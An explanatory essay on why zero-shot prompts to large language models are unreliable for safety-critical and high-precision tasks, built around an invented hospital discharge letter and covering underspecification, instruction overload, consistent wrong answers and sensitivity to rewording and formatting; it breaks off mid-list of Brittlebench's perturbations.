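# Reliability limits of zero-shot prompting for safety-critical and high-precision uses of large language models

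## What is zero-shot prompting, and when is an error costly?

Zero-shot prompting means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do a task without giving it any worked examples. The user describes the task in ordinary words and adds whatever material it concerns. "Translate this sentence into French" is a zero-shot prompt, and so is a two-page instruction for drafting a lease. If the user adds a few finished examples of the task, which researchers call demonstrations, the prompt becomes a few-shot prompt.

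Zero-shot prompting takes little effort, and current models handle many such requests correctly. Problems arise when a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The answer can change with the wording of the prompt, from one run to the next, and when the provider releases a new version of the model. A system that is right 95% of the time may be useful for drafting text but unfit to keep medical records.

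### A discharge letter and a medication record

Suppose a family doctor's practice receives letters from the local hospital and wants the medicines in them entered in its database. Someone at the practice writes this prompt:

> Read the hospital discharge letter below. List every medicine the patient should take after discharge. For each one, give the drug, dose, unit and frequency.

Below it goes a letter, here an invented one:

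> Mrs K., aged 78, came to us with nausea and a slow pulse. On admission she was taking digoxin 250 micrograms once daily and furosemide 40 mg once daily. Her digoxin level was too high. We stopped digoxin for three days and restarted it at 125 micrograms once daily. Furosemide continues unchanged. Please repeat her blood tests in one week.

Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. Furosemide removes excess fluid. The correct record has two lines:

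| Drug | Dose | Unit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin | 125 | micrograms | once daily |
| Furosemide | 40 | mg | once daily |

The prompt is zero-shot because it includes no earlier letter with its finished record beside it.

### How a model turns the prompt into a record

A language model, in the definition that Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, give, estimates a probability distribution over text. It handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a group of digits. During training the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, and Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, describe its later use as the same step over and over. The software splits the prompt and the letter into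 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again, until it produces a token that marks the end. If x is the prompt with its letter and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

Pr(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

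In Mrs K.'s case, the software picks a number just after "digoxin". Both 125 and 250 appear next to that word in the letter, so both are candidates. The model might give 125 a probability of 0.93 and 250 a probability of 0.06 (the figures are made up). The software adds the number it picks to the text, and the model uses that text to predict what comes next. This basic procedure doesn't check a drug database or go back to change a token already chosen. The way the software picks among the candidates is one reason runs can differ.

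### Where the terms come from

Developers used to adapt a language model to a task usually by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead tested OpenAI's GPT-3 without further training and specified each task only in the prompt. They called a test zero-shot if the prompt contained no demonstrations, one-shot if it contained one, and few-shot if it contained more, typically 10 to 100. Their example, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), is a translation task. The zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction to translate English to French and the word "cheese" followed by an arrow. The few-shot prompt adds solved pairs between the two, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer". Earlier writers had sometimes used "zero-shot"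 even for prompts with demonstrations, as long as the model wasn't retrained, so Brown and colleagues narrowed the term to avoid confusion.

Demonstrations helped GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where it scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Brown and colleagues also noted that the comparison could be "unfairly hard" on the zero-shot setting. They point out that a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres may not know what the table should include or how it should look.

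Two later developments made zero-shot prompts far more useful. One was instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many different tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow instructions in general. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 datasets in this form, with ten instruction templates for each, and tested the model only on kinds of task excluded from the tuning. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although it was smaller. Much of the gain came from the instructions themselves, since tuning on inputs and outputs alone led to substantially worse performance on unfamiliar tasks.

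The other development was prompting the model to write out intermediate steps. Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to zero-shot prompts, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With one OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic problems of MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. The steps become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, so it can use a subtotal to calculate a sum.

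Developers now train this behaviour in. In the method described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model makes several attempts at a problem, a fixed rule checks the final answers, and training strengthens the attempts that scored better than the group's average. During this training, an early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate work before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes several levels of reasoning effort, and users can no longer switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it lists.

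### Why people leave the examples out

For the doctor's practice, a labelled example is a real letter paired with a record that a pharmacist has checked. Fine-tuning would require thousands of these examples, while a zero-shot prompt requires none and saves the practice from having to train and run its own model. Wang and colleagues give both advantages as reasons for the method's spread. Li (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Zero-shot Prompt Design for In-context Learning*, adds that such prompts are easy to read and simpler to design, since only the instruction has to be right.

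The length of a demonstration also matters. A demonstration of word translation fits on one line, but one for the medication record is an entire letter full of private details, and three such letters would cover few of the ways in which hospital doctors write. Larger tasks are even harder to demonstrate. OpenAI states in its guide *Prompt engineering* that GPT-5 can build the visible part of a web application from a single prompt without examples, whereas somebody would have to build an application first to demonstrate that task.

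Some developers also advise against examples because they can make the output worse. DeepSeek-AI found that few-shot prompts consistently worsened DeepSeek-R1's performance and recommends describing the problem and output format directly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* suggested that users of its earlier reasoning models try prompts without examples first, then add a few if the output has complex requirements. Anthropic, by contrast, advised including three to five examples in October 2025, saying that they reduce misinterpretation and enforce a uniform structure. In July 2026 it still counted examples among the most reliable ways to steer format.

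OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises trimming prompts but makes an exception for examples that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap, which narrows the disagreement. A medication record with four fixed fields is close to a textbook case of such a requirement. The practice may have good cost reasons to use a zero-shot prompt, but it should not assume that this is also the most dependable choice.

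### Accuracy and reliability

Li writes the search for a good prompt as an optimisation problem:

P* = arg max over P of E[ S( f(P, x), y ) ]

Here P is the prompt, x an input such as a letter, y the correct output, f(P, x) the model's output, and S a score for how well the output matches. E is the average over all the inputs. The best prompt, P*, is the one with the highest average score, or accuracy, which is what most benchmarks report. But a system that averages 90% might always fail on the same tenth of the letters, or it might fail on each letter one time in ten. The practice could learn to send the first system's difficult letters to a person, but it couldn't trust any single record from the second.

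Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct outputs over repeated runs and over equivalent inputs. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning in which each model answers every question ten times, reports both accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and consistency is the share of questions that the model gets right all ten times. A model that always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and gets each of the other 50 right in six runs out of ten, would score 80% on accuracy and 50% on consistency.

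A model's score can stay the same between runs even when its individual answers change. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about drawings of buildings, a model named Terra answered the same 96 items in two rounds and got 46 right each time. Between rounds, ten answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Terra was therefore right both times on only 36 items (37.5%), although its accuracy in each round was 48%.

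Changes of wording have a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the rate at which a model was right on one wording and wrong on another reached more than 23%. Overall accuracy can also fall. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the task instruction away from the sentence to be classified, and accuracy dropped by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and dataset. Their main conclusions concern small open-weight models, and the same change did not affect accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, so the strongest current systems may not show an effect of this size.

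Repeatability is not enough either, because a prompt could return 250 micrograms for Mrs K. on every run and still be wrong. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read text from sports fans and other visitors and predicted the rating each person had given. Over three runs on 11,020 sessions, 80.9% of sessions received the same prediction every time, but predictions agreed with the true rating only 67% of the time. If both figures hold for the same sessions, at least one session in eight received the same wrong prediction all three times.

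### Two kinds of costly error

A use is safety-critical if an error can injure someone, and high-precision if a small error makes the result useless. A use often has one of these properties without the other. A note that tells an ambulance crew where to go first can be loosely worded and still work, but the wrong choice of patient may kill someone. An error in a bookkeeper's ledger endangers nobody, but one misplaced digit stops the totals from matching, and a nearly right entry is no more useful than a wildly wrong one. The same is true of a unit conversion used to make a machine part. By contrast, when a shop sorts ten thousand customer reviews into positive and negative, a few mistakes barely change the count.

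In high-precision work, long outputs are also a problem because each added field is another chance for error. A letter with eight medicines fills 32 fields. If each field has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, only about 72% of such letters yield a record with no mistakes.

The medication record belongs to both kinds. Here are two wrong records that a model could plausibly produce from Mrs K.'s letter:

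| Record | Drug | Dose | Unit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Digoxin | 125 | mg | once daily |
| Wrong unit | Furosemide | 40 | mg | once daily |
| Old dose | Digoxin | 250 | micrograms | once daily |
| Old dose | Furosemide | 40 | mg | once daily |

Each record has seven of its eight fields right, so a test that counts correct fields scores both at 87.5%. The wrong unit is numerically the much larger error, since 125 mg is a thousand times the intended dose, but it is also easier to catch. A pharmacist would have to dispense a thousand tablets a day, and prescribing software with a maximum dose for digoxin would reject the entry before that. If a person or a program does check the dose, the likely result is a phone call and a delay.

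The old dose is off by a factor of two but looks normal. Pharmacies stock digoxin in that strength. Mrs K. has taken it before, so she has no reason to object, and if the doctor looks up her earlier prescriptions, they will seem to confirm it. Only a person who compares the record with the letter would find the mistake. If nobody does, she goes back to the dose that put her in hospital and risks a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance.

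## What does a task description leave undecided?

Mrs K.'s letter gives two doses of digoxin, but the prompt settles which one belongs in the record, because it asks only for medicines to take after discharge. Suppose the hospital had also changed her furosemide and written:

> Furosemide 80 mg once daily for one week, then 40 mg once daily.

Both doses now apply after discharge, and the record has one field for the dose. A model could enter 80 mg, enter 40 mg, or write two lines for furosemide. All three satisfy the prompt, but their consequences differ. If the practice's software renews the recorded dose, an entry of 80 mg leaves Mrs K. on twice the intended long-term dose. Too much furosemide lowers the potassium in her blood, and low potassium makes digoxin more toxic.

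Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits an essential requirement and so allows several valid but incompatible outputs. The practice's prompt omits quite a few requirements, including whether to list a painkiller that the patient takes only when needed, whether to write 125 micrograms or 0.125 mg, and what to enter if the letter gives no frequency.

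Sometimes the letter itself omits a fact the task needs. If the hospital doctor had written only "digoxin restarted at a lower dose", no wording of the prompt could supply the number. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses "underspecification" only for missing facts of this kind and calls a request with several possible meanings "ambiguous". On this view, missing facts are harder to spot because the competing readings of an ambiguous request can be found in its wording. A model can assume a value for a missing fact without saying so and still produce a confident answer.

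### How models handle an unstated requirement

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt's writer has in mind but doesn't state. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and omitted the other ten. They varied which ten were stated so that they could compare how often models met the same requirement with and without being told. A Python script or a second language model checked every output, and the second model's verdicts matched a human's 95.6% of the time.

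Yang and colleagues ran the prompts on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which they count as guessing it. But accuracy on a requirement was on average 22.6% lower when the prompt omitted it, and 93.1% lower in the worst case.

The models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, probably because developers train models to write that way for everyone. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply to some inputs but not others. A rule for furosemide's two doses would be conditional, since it matters only when a letter changes a dose partway.

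The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable. Accuracy on a requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the prompts left it out as when they stated it. To study updates, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

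A developer who tests a prompt on a handful of inputs will probably miss such a gap. Let r be the share of inputs to which a requirement applies, v the share of those on which the model violates it, and s the chance that a reader notices. To find the problem with probability q, the reader has to inspect this many outputs:

N = log(1 − q) / log(1 − r × v × s)

Suppose one letter in twenty changes a dose partway through, the model handles half of these wrongly, and the reader always notices the error. The practice would then need to check 119 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, and it would have to start again after a model update.

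These models are now old, but Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in health advice and lesson planning. On those two tasks, accuracy was 83.6% for stated requirements and 59.5% for unstated ones, and the models guessed only 25.1% of the latter. The strongest current models may well guess more. But general ability helps mainly with requirements that most people share, and a model can't infer from it whether this particular practice wants one line for furosemide or two.

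### Why not state everything?

Adding a few important rules to the prompt works, but models follow rules less reliably as more are added. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Some requirements conflicted, such as explaining code to a beginner while describing all its error handling. Models also stopped meeting some requirements that had no obvious conflict.

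Newer models show the same decline. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 constraints at a time and checked each constraint with a program. The share of outputs that met every constraint fell below half at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. With eight constraints, the models on average met each one about 41% of the time, but all eight only 5.7% of the time.

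Those thresholds are too pessimistic for a medication record, because many of Vasileva's constraints are closer to word puzzles, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". The models failed nearly 30% of the time even with a single constraint. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested easier rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, still made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules. Models are also improving. GPT-5.2 fell below Vasileva's halfway mark at two constraints, while GPT-5.5 reached seven. But every model in these studies eventually fails as the list of rules grows. In a test by Eliav, described in Kutomanov's survey of the field, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule once the prompt contained 80 rules.

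Researchers disagree about why models fail when given several instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the failures to interference between instructions, in which case rewriting or separating the ones that clash could help. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent. A model that broke one constraint was only slightly more likely to break another, usually because both depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. If so, the failures accumulate, and rearranging the list won't help much. Vasileva's direct measurement across 601 pairs of constraints is good evidence for accumulation in that test, but the program that built the prompts had already removed incompatible pairs. Real prompts contain some of these pairs, and Yang and colleagues found clear conflicts in about 11% of the prompts they studied.

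Extra detail can even hurt performance when it misleads the model. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), 47 programming problems became easier for several models after the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, which suggests that something in the original wording had misled the models. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes leave out requirements that a model already meets, but keep testing for them. The practice should include a rule about changing doses in its prompt but can probably leave out an instruction to write in English.

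### Asking instead of guessing

Models only sometimes ask for clarification when a prompt leaves out information they need. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the key reference from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions and answered the rest. The error rate among the answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

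Most wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "might", to warn the reader. The share without one was about 73% for shortened questions and 78% for complete questions. Sadi and colleagues ran the models with reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, so models that reason at length might ask for clarification more often.

Part of the problem is that models rarely point out ambiguity when answering a question, even though they can to some extent recognise it when asked to judge the question (*Knowing but Not Showing*, 2026). The paper also found that adding a document to the prompt made models even less likely to ask for clarification. The practice's prompt always includes a letter, which may have the same effect.

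The practice could add an instruction to flag anything unclear. But in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), about half of the programming requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were clear. If a similar rate held for letters, staff would spend about half their checking time on records that didn't need it. That may be acceptable for digoxin, provided the model also flags the letters that really are unclear.

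### A description as a prior

How useful a task description is depends on how much it leaves open and whether it fits the task. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) quantify both in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* by treating the description as a Bayesian prior, a set of probabilities that express what someone believes before seeing any data. The unknown is the task, and the demonstrations are the data.

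They work this out for a task simple enough to solve exactly. The task is defined by d unknown numbers, w₁ to w_d. An input is another d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and the correct output is w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. A demonstration shows one input with its output, plus some random noise. Loosely, each unknown number stands for one thing a description might settle, such as which dose to enter.

Without a description, each w has a mean of zero and a variance of τ₀², so a large τ₀ means the task could be almost anything. A description gives a best guess, m, for each w. If it describes the right task, the true w lies within about τ of m. A smaller τ leaves a narrower range for w, and Nguyen and colleagues define the description's specificity as c = 1/τ².

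A description may also be about the wrong task, for example because it is out of date. The practice would have this problem if it changed what its database should contain but forgot to update the prompt. The relevance probability, p, is the chance that the description is about the right task. With probability 1 − p, the guesses have nothing to do with the task. (Nguyen and colleagues call p "reliability", which could be confused with the reliability of a model's outputs.)

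A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations that could show whether the description is relevant. The best a predictor can do is to trust it in proportion to p and use pm as its estimate of w. Across many tasks, m has variance τ₀² − τ², and its covariance with w is p(τ₀² − τ²), because the two are related only when the description is relevant. The expected squared error for one of the numbers is therefore

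E(w − pm)² = τ₀² − 2p²(τ₀² − τ²) + p²(τ₀² − τ²) = (1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²

The inputs have variance 1, so the error in the output is the sum over all d numbers:

zero-shot error = [(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] d

A more specific description shrinks only the second term. If p is below 1, the first term stays, however precise the description is.

To express a description's value, Nguyen and colleagues count how many demonstrations a predictor would need, without the description, to reach the same error. Take d = 5 and τ₀² = 10. The errors below follow from the model, and the values in demonstrations are theirs:

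| Description | Expected squared error | Worth in demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Relevant for certain (p = 1), τ = 1 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Relevant for certain (p = 1), τ = 0.1 | 0.05 | about 106 |
| Perhaps irrelevant (p = 0.9), τ = 1 | 13.6 | 4.1 |
| Perhaps irrelevant (p = 0.9), τ = 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| Relevant for certain, τ = 0.1, but covers only four of the five numbers | 10.0 | 4.6 |

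The figure of 106 comes from comparing two errors. When τ₀ is large, a predictor given t demonstrations and no description has an error of about d/(t − d − 1). A predictor given only the description has an error of dτ², or d/c. The two are equal when t = c + d + 1 = 100 + 5 + 1 = 106.

At p = 0.9 the description leaves far more error, and a few demonstrations are enough to match it. Each of the first d demonstrations settles roughly one direction in which the task could vary, so after t of them, d − t directions remain open and the error is about (d − t)τ₀². Even an infinitely specific description leaves an error of (1 − p²)τ₀²d. The two errors are equal when t = p²d, so the number of demonstrations such a description can match approaches p²d as τ₀ grows. Here p²d is 4.05, and at τ₀² = 10 the number is slightly higher, about 4.7.

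A one-in-ten chance of irrelevance thus removes more than 95% of the description's value, measured in demonstrations. The description still cuts the error from 50 to 9.5, but most of its value came from the further reduction to 0.05, which takes a hundred demonstrations. High-precision work depends on that further reduction.

The table's last row best matches underspecification. A description that is certainly relevant and very precise, but omits one number in five, is worth 4.6 demonstrations instead of 106. Making the stated parts more exact barely helps, since nearly all the remaining error comes from the part left out. Similarly, the practice could define "drug", "unit" and "frequency" at great length and still have no rule for two doses.

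The value p²d is specific to this model, but Nguyen and colleagues show that some ceiling exists for any priors with finite variance, because the zero-shot squared error is at least 1 − p times the error with no description. Their model assumes that the input carries no clue about whether the description is relevant, although a letter headed "Outpatient clinic" would strongly suggest that a prompt about discharge letters doesn't fit. Demonstrations also supply such clues. After 100 of them, the doubtful description with τ = 0.1 is worth another 83.5 demonstrations.

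### Do language models use descriptions this well?

The formulas describe an ideal predictor. Nguyen and colleagues tested how close real models come to it by giving six of them a few numbers scattered around a hidden average and asking for the next number. Some prompts added a description of roughly where the average lay and how precise that estimate was. The most precise description helped an ideal predictor as much as 34.6 demonstrations would.

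Without reasoning mode, none of the five models that could be tested gained a third of that. GPT-6 Sol gained the equivalent of about 10 demonstrations and Claude Opus 4.6 about 6. With reasoning mode on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost as well as the ideal. Claude Haiku 5.5 did badly when it had only one number, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors.

Another version correctly warned that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. The ideal value fell to 5.0 demonstrations. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1. A large difference is unsurprising, because reasoning lets a model work out how far the numbers contradict the description.

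None of these number prompts was zero-shot, since each contained at least one number from the series. A smaller test did include zero-shot prompts, with descriptions in ordinary words. The models had to predict which of two folders a message belonged in. The filing rule was one of 60, and a note narrowed down the possibilities. When the prompt contained no sorted messages, a note that left two possible rules helped an ideal predictor as much as 3.7 demonstrations would. The equivalent was 3.6 demonstrations for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 3.3 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. When the note had a 50% chance of being wrong, its value fell to 1.3 demonstrations for the ideal predictor, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.6 for GPT-6 Sol.

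A vaguer note was true and narrowed the 60 possible rules to 20, but on its own it didn't change any predictions. For any given message, a quarter of the possible rules led to folder A, both before and after the note was added.

These results show that the best models can weigh a description sensibly when the prompt states how precise and trustworthy the description is, but real prompts almost never do. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the looser phrase "give or take" instead of a stated distribution, it often repeated the description's number and ignored the evidence. They caution that their tasks are synthetic and that the results do not show that models follow instructions reliably where the consequences are serious.

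The account also concerns average error and, like an accuracy score, does not measure run-to-run variation.

### When every answer agrees

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that an underspecified prompt often produces the same answer on different runs. Several methods for checking AI-written code assume that the answers will differ. For the same reason, the practice can't rely on sending each letter through the model ten times and having a person look at any record that changed.

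One of their examples is a task to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. "Maximum value" could mean the largest number of any kind or the largest whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number of any kind every time. The task's tests required the largest whole number, so every program was wrong in the same way.

Richter and Papadakis looked for this pattern in three sets of Python problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used both the original problems and versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For each problem, they generated ten programs with a model and ran them on the same inputs. If all ten behaved identically, the model had followed the same reading of the problem each time.

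This happened for 50% to 73% of tasks in the altered versions of MBPP, a set of 378 short problems, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. Even with 25 programs per task, it happened for 24% to 62%. The models agreed on a wrong program for 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency was on average 2.8 times as high on altered tasks as on the originals, so varying answers may well be a sign of an unclear prompt. The user learns little when the answers agree. If ten runs all enter 80 mg for Mrs K.'s furosemide, the practice learns only which reading of the prompt the model tends to produce.

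The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Altering the descriptions made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems whose sample inputs and outputs partly make up for missing words. The alterations to MBPP were artificial and sometimes severe, and newer models have surpassed all three that were tested, so the rates for a real prompt and a current model could be much lower. But the problem also arises without alteration, since the models agreed on wrong programs for 18% to 32% of the original LiveCodeBench tasks.

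Richter and Papadakis also simulated a system that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below its 75.8% on the original descriptions. Across the altered sets, the system returned a wrong program without asking any questions on between 11% and 50% of tasks, because all the sampled programs agreed.

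Drawing more samples helps somewhat. A developer needs about 300 identical results to be 95% confident that the next run has less than a 1% chance of producing a different interpretation of the task. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of doing this for all 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. Even then, the developer would know only that the model rarely produces another interpretation, and the model may never produce the intended one.

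## Why does rewording a prompt change the answer?

A colleague at the practice might reword the prompt "List every medicine the patient should take after discharge" to "Identify all medicines the patient is to take once discharged". A pharmacist would produce the same record from either version, but a language model may not. Researchers use the term "prompt sensitivity" for a change in a model's answers or accuracy when someone alters a prompt without changing its meaning.

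The last condition is easy to break by accident. If the colleague had written "continue" instead of "take", the prompt would no longer clearly cover medicines the hospital had just started, and a different record might be the right response.

### From words to probabilities

A reworded prompt reaches the model as a different sequence of tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, where each token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it. The vectors these layers produce are called hidden states, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from the one at the last position. No step first reduces the original and reworded prompts to a shared meaning. Training may lead the model to treat them almost alike, but the probabilities will rarely be identical.

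Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put a limit on how far the probabilities can differ. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let y be a possible next token. If h₀ and h₁ are close, then approximately

log Pr(y | h₁) − log Pr(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log Pr(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient, ∇log Pr, measures how steeply the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

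|log Pr(y | h₁) − log Pr(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log Pr(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

again approximately. The two wordings must give y nearly the same probability if their hidden states are close together or if the model barely reacts to the difference between them. A large value on the right allows the probabilities to differ but doesn't show that they do.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models of at most 4 billion parameters. They combined 12 templates (the fixed text around a question) with 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

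They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they scaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only between much longer vectors. Some of the growth in distance may come from the numbers in a language model's hidden states getting larger from layer to layer.

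An intervention gives better evidence. Liu and Chu ran a prompt partway through a model, replaced its hidden state with the one from the reworded prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5 4B, rewording normally changed the log probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state three quarters of the way through cut the difference to 0.73, a factor of about two. Some reduction was almost inevitable, since the swap makes the two computations partly the same. Replacing it one quarter of the way through is more informative, because the difference was still 1.66. The remaining layers therefore restored two thirds of the original difference, presumably because they still drew on the other tokens of the original prompt.

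Typing errors usually changed the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then synonyms. A typing error can split a common word into unusual tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged.

Liu and Chu also analysed the model's raw score for the next token, which it later converts into a probability. In all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in this score than the question did. Part of this influence may be harmless. Some of the templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. Ending with "Answer:" probably raises the scores of A, B, C and D together, which doesn't change which letter has the highest score.

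### When a small shift changes the answer

A shift in probability matters only if it changes which token the software picks. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token, and the colleague's new wording multiplies the odds of the first number against the second by 0.6. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect on Mrs K.'s digoxin and on the version of her letter that gives two doses of furosemide.

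| Next number | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Digoxin: 125 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Digoxin: 250 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Furosemide: 80 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Furosemide: 40 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Rewording the prompt changes the furosemide entry from 80 to 40 because the odds favored 80 by only 1.2 to 1, but the digoxin entry stays at 125, which was favored by about 15 to 1. In general, the answer changes if the new wording shifts the odds against the leading candidate by a larger factor than its advantage.

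Prompt sensitivity is linked to underspecification because a trivial edit can decide a choice that the prompt leaves open. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on unstated requirements varies more across prompts, which fits this explanation. A rule about changing doses would widen the gap between the two numbers, so later edits would be less likely to change the answer.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found similar results. The researchers took 12,000 instructions, made ten altered versions of each, and had one model respond to all of them and another score the responses. Scores tended to vary less across versions when instructions used specific terms, such as "validate function parameters" rather than "check the inputs", or spelled out the form of the answer. Some alterations added irrelevant facts or deliberate vagueness, so the study is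 only loosely about rewording. Its main statistical result was that instructions with high average scores also had less variable scores. This may partly reflect the 100-point ceiling, because a response that already scores 95 has little room to rise.

### A 76-point gap from formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts without changing the words. They changed features such as capital letters, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats.

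That was the extreme case. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats for each task was 7.5 points. The prompts were few-shot. Trying more formats can widen the gap but never narrow it, so such figures are hard to compare across studies.

Two other findings have held up better than the number. First, a format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so there was no generally good format to recommend. Second, neither larger models nor instruction tuning removed the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work with the same result. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat, average performance rose, but so did the standard deviation across prompts, from 0.133 to 0.156.

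### What Brittlebench found

These models are old. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether current models have the same problem. It covered two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

They altered the questions of existing benchmarks in four ways:

- **Word-level changes** add typing errors, delete small words such as "of", insert spaces, or split and merge words.
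- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context** gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrases** reword the question, with GPT-4o as the writer.

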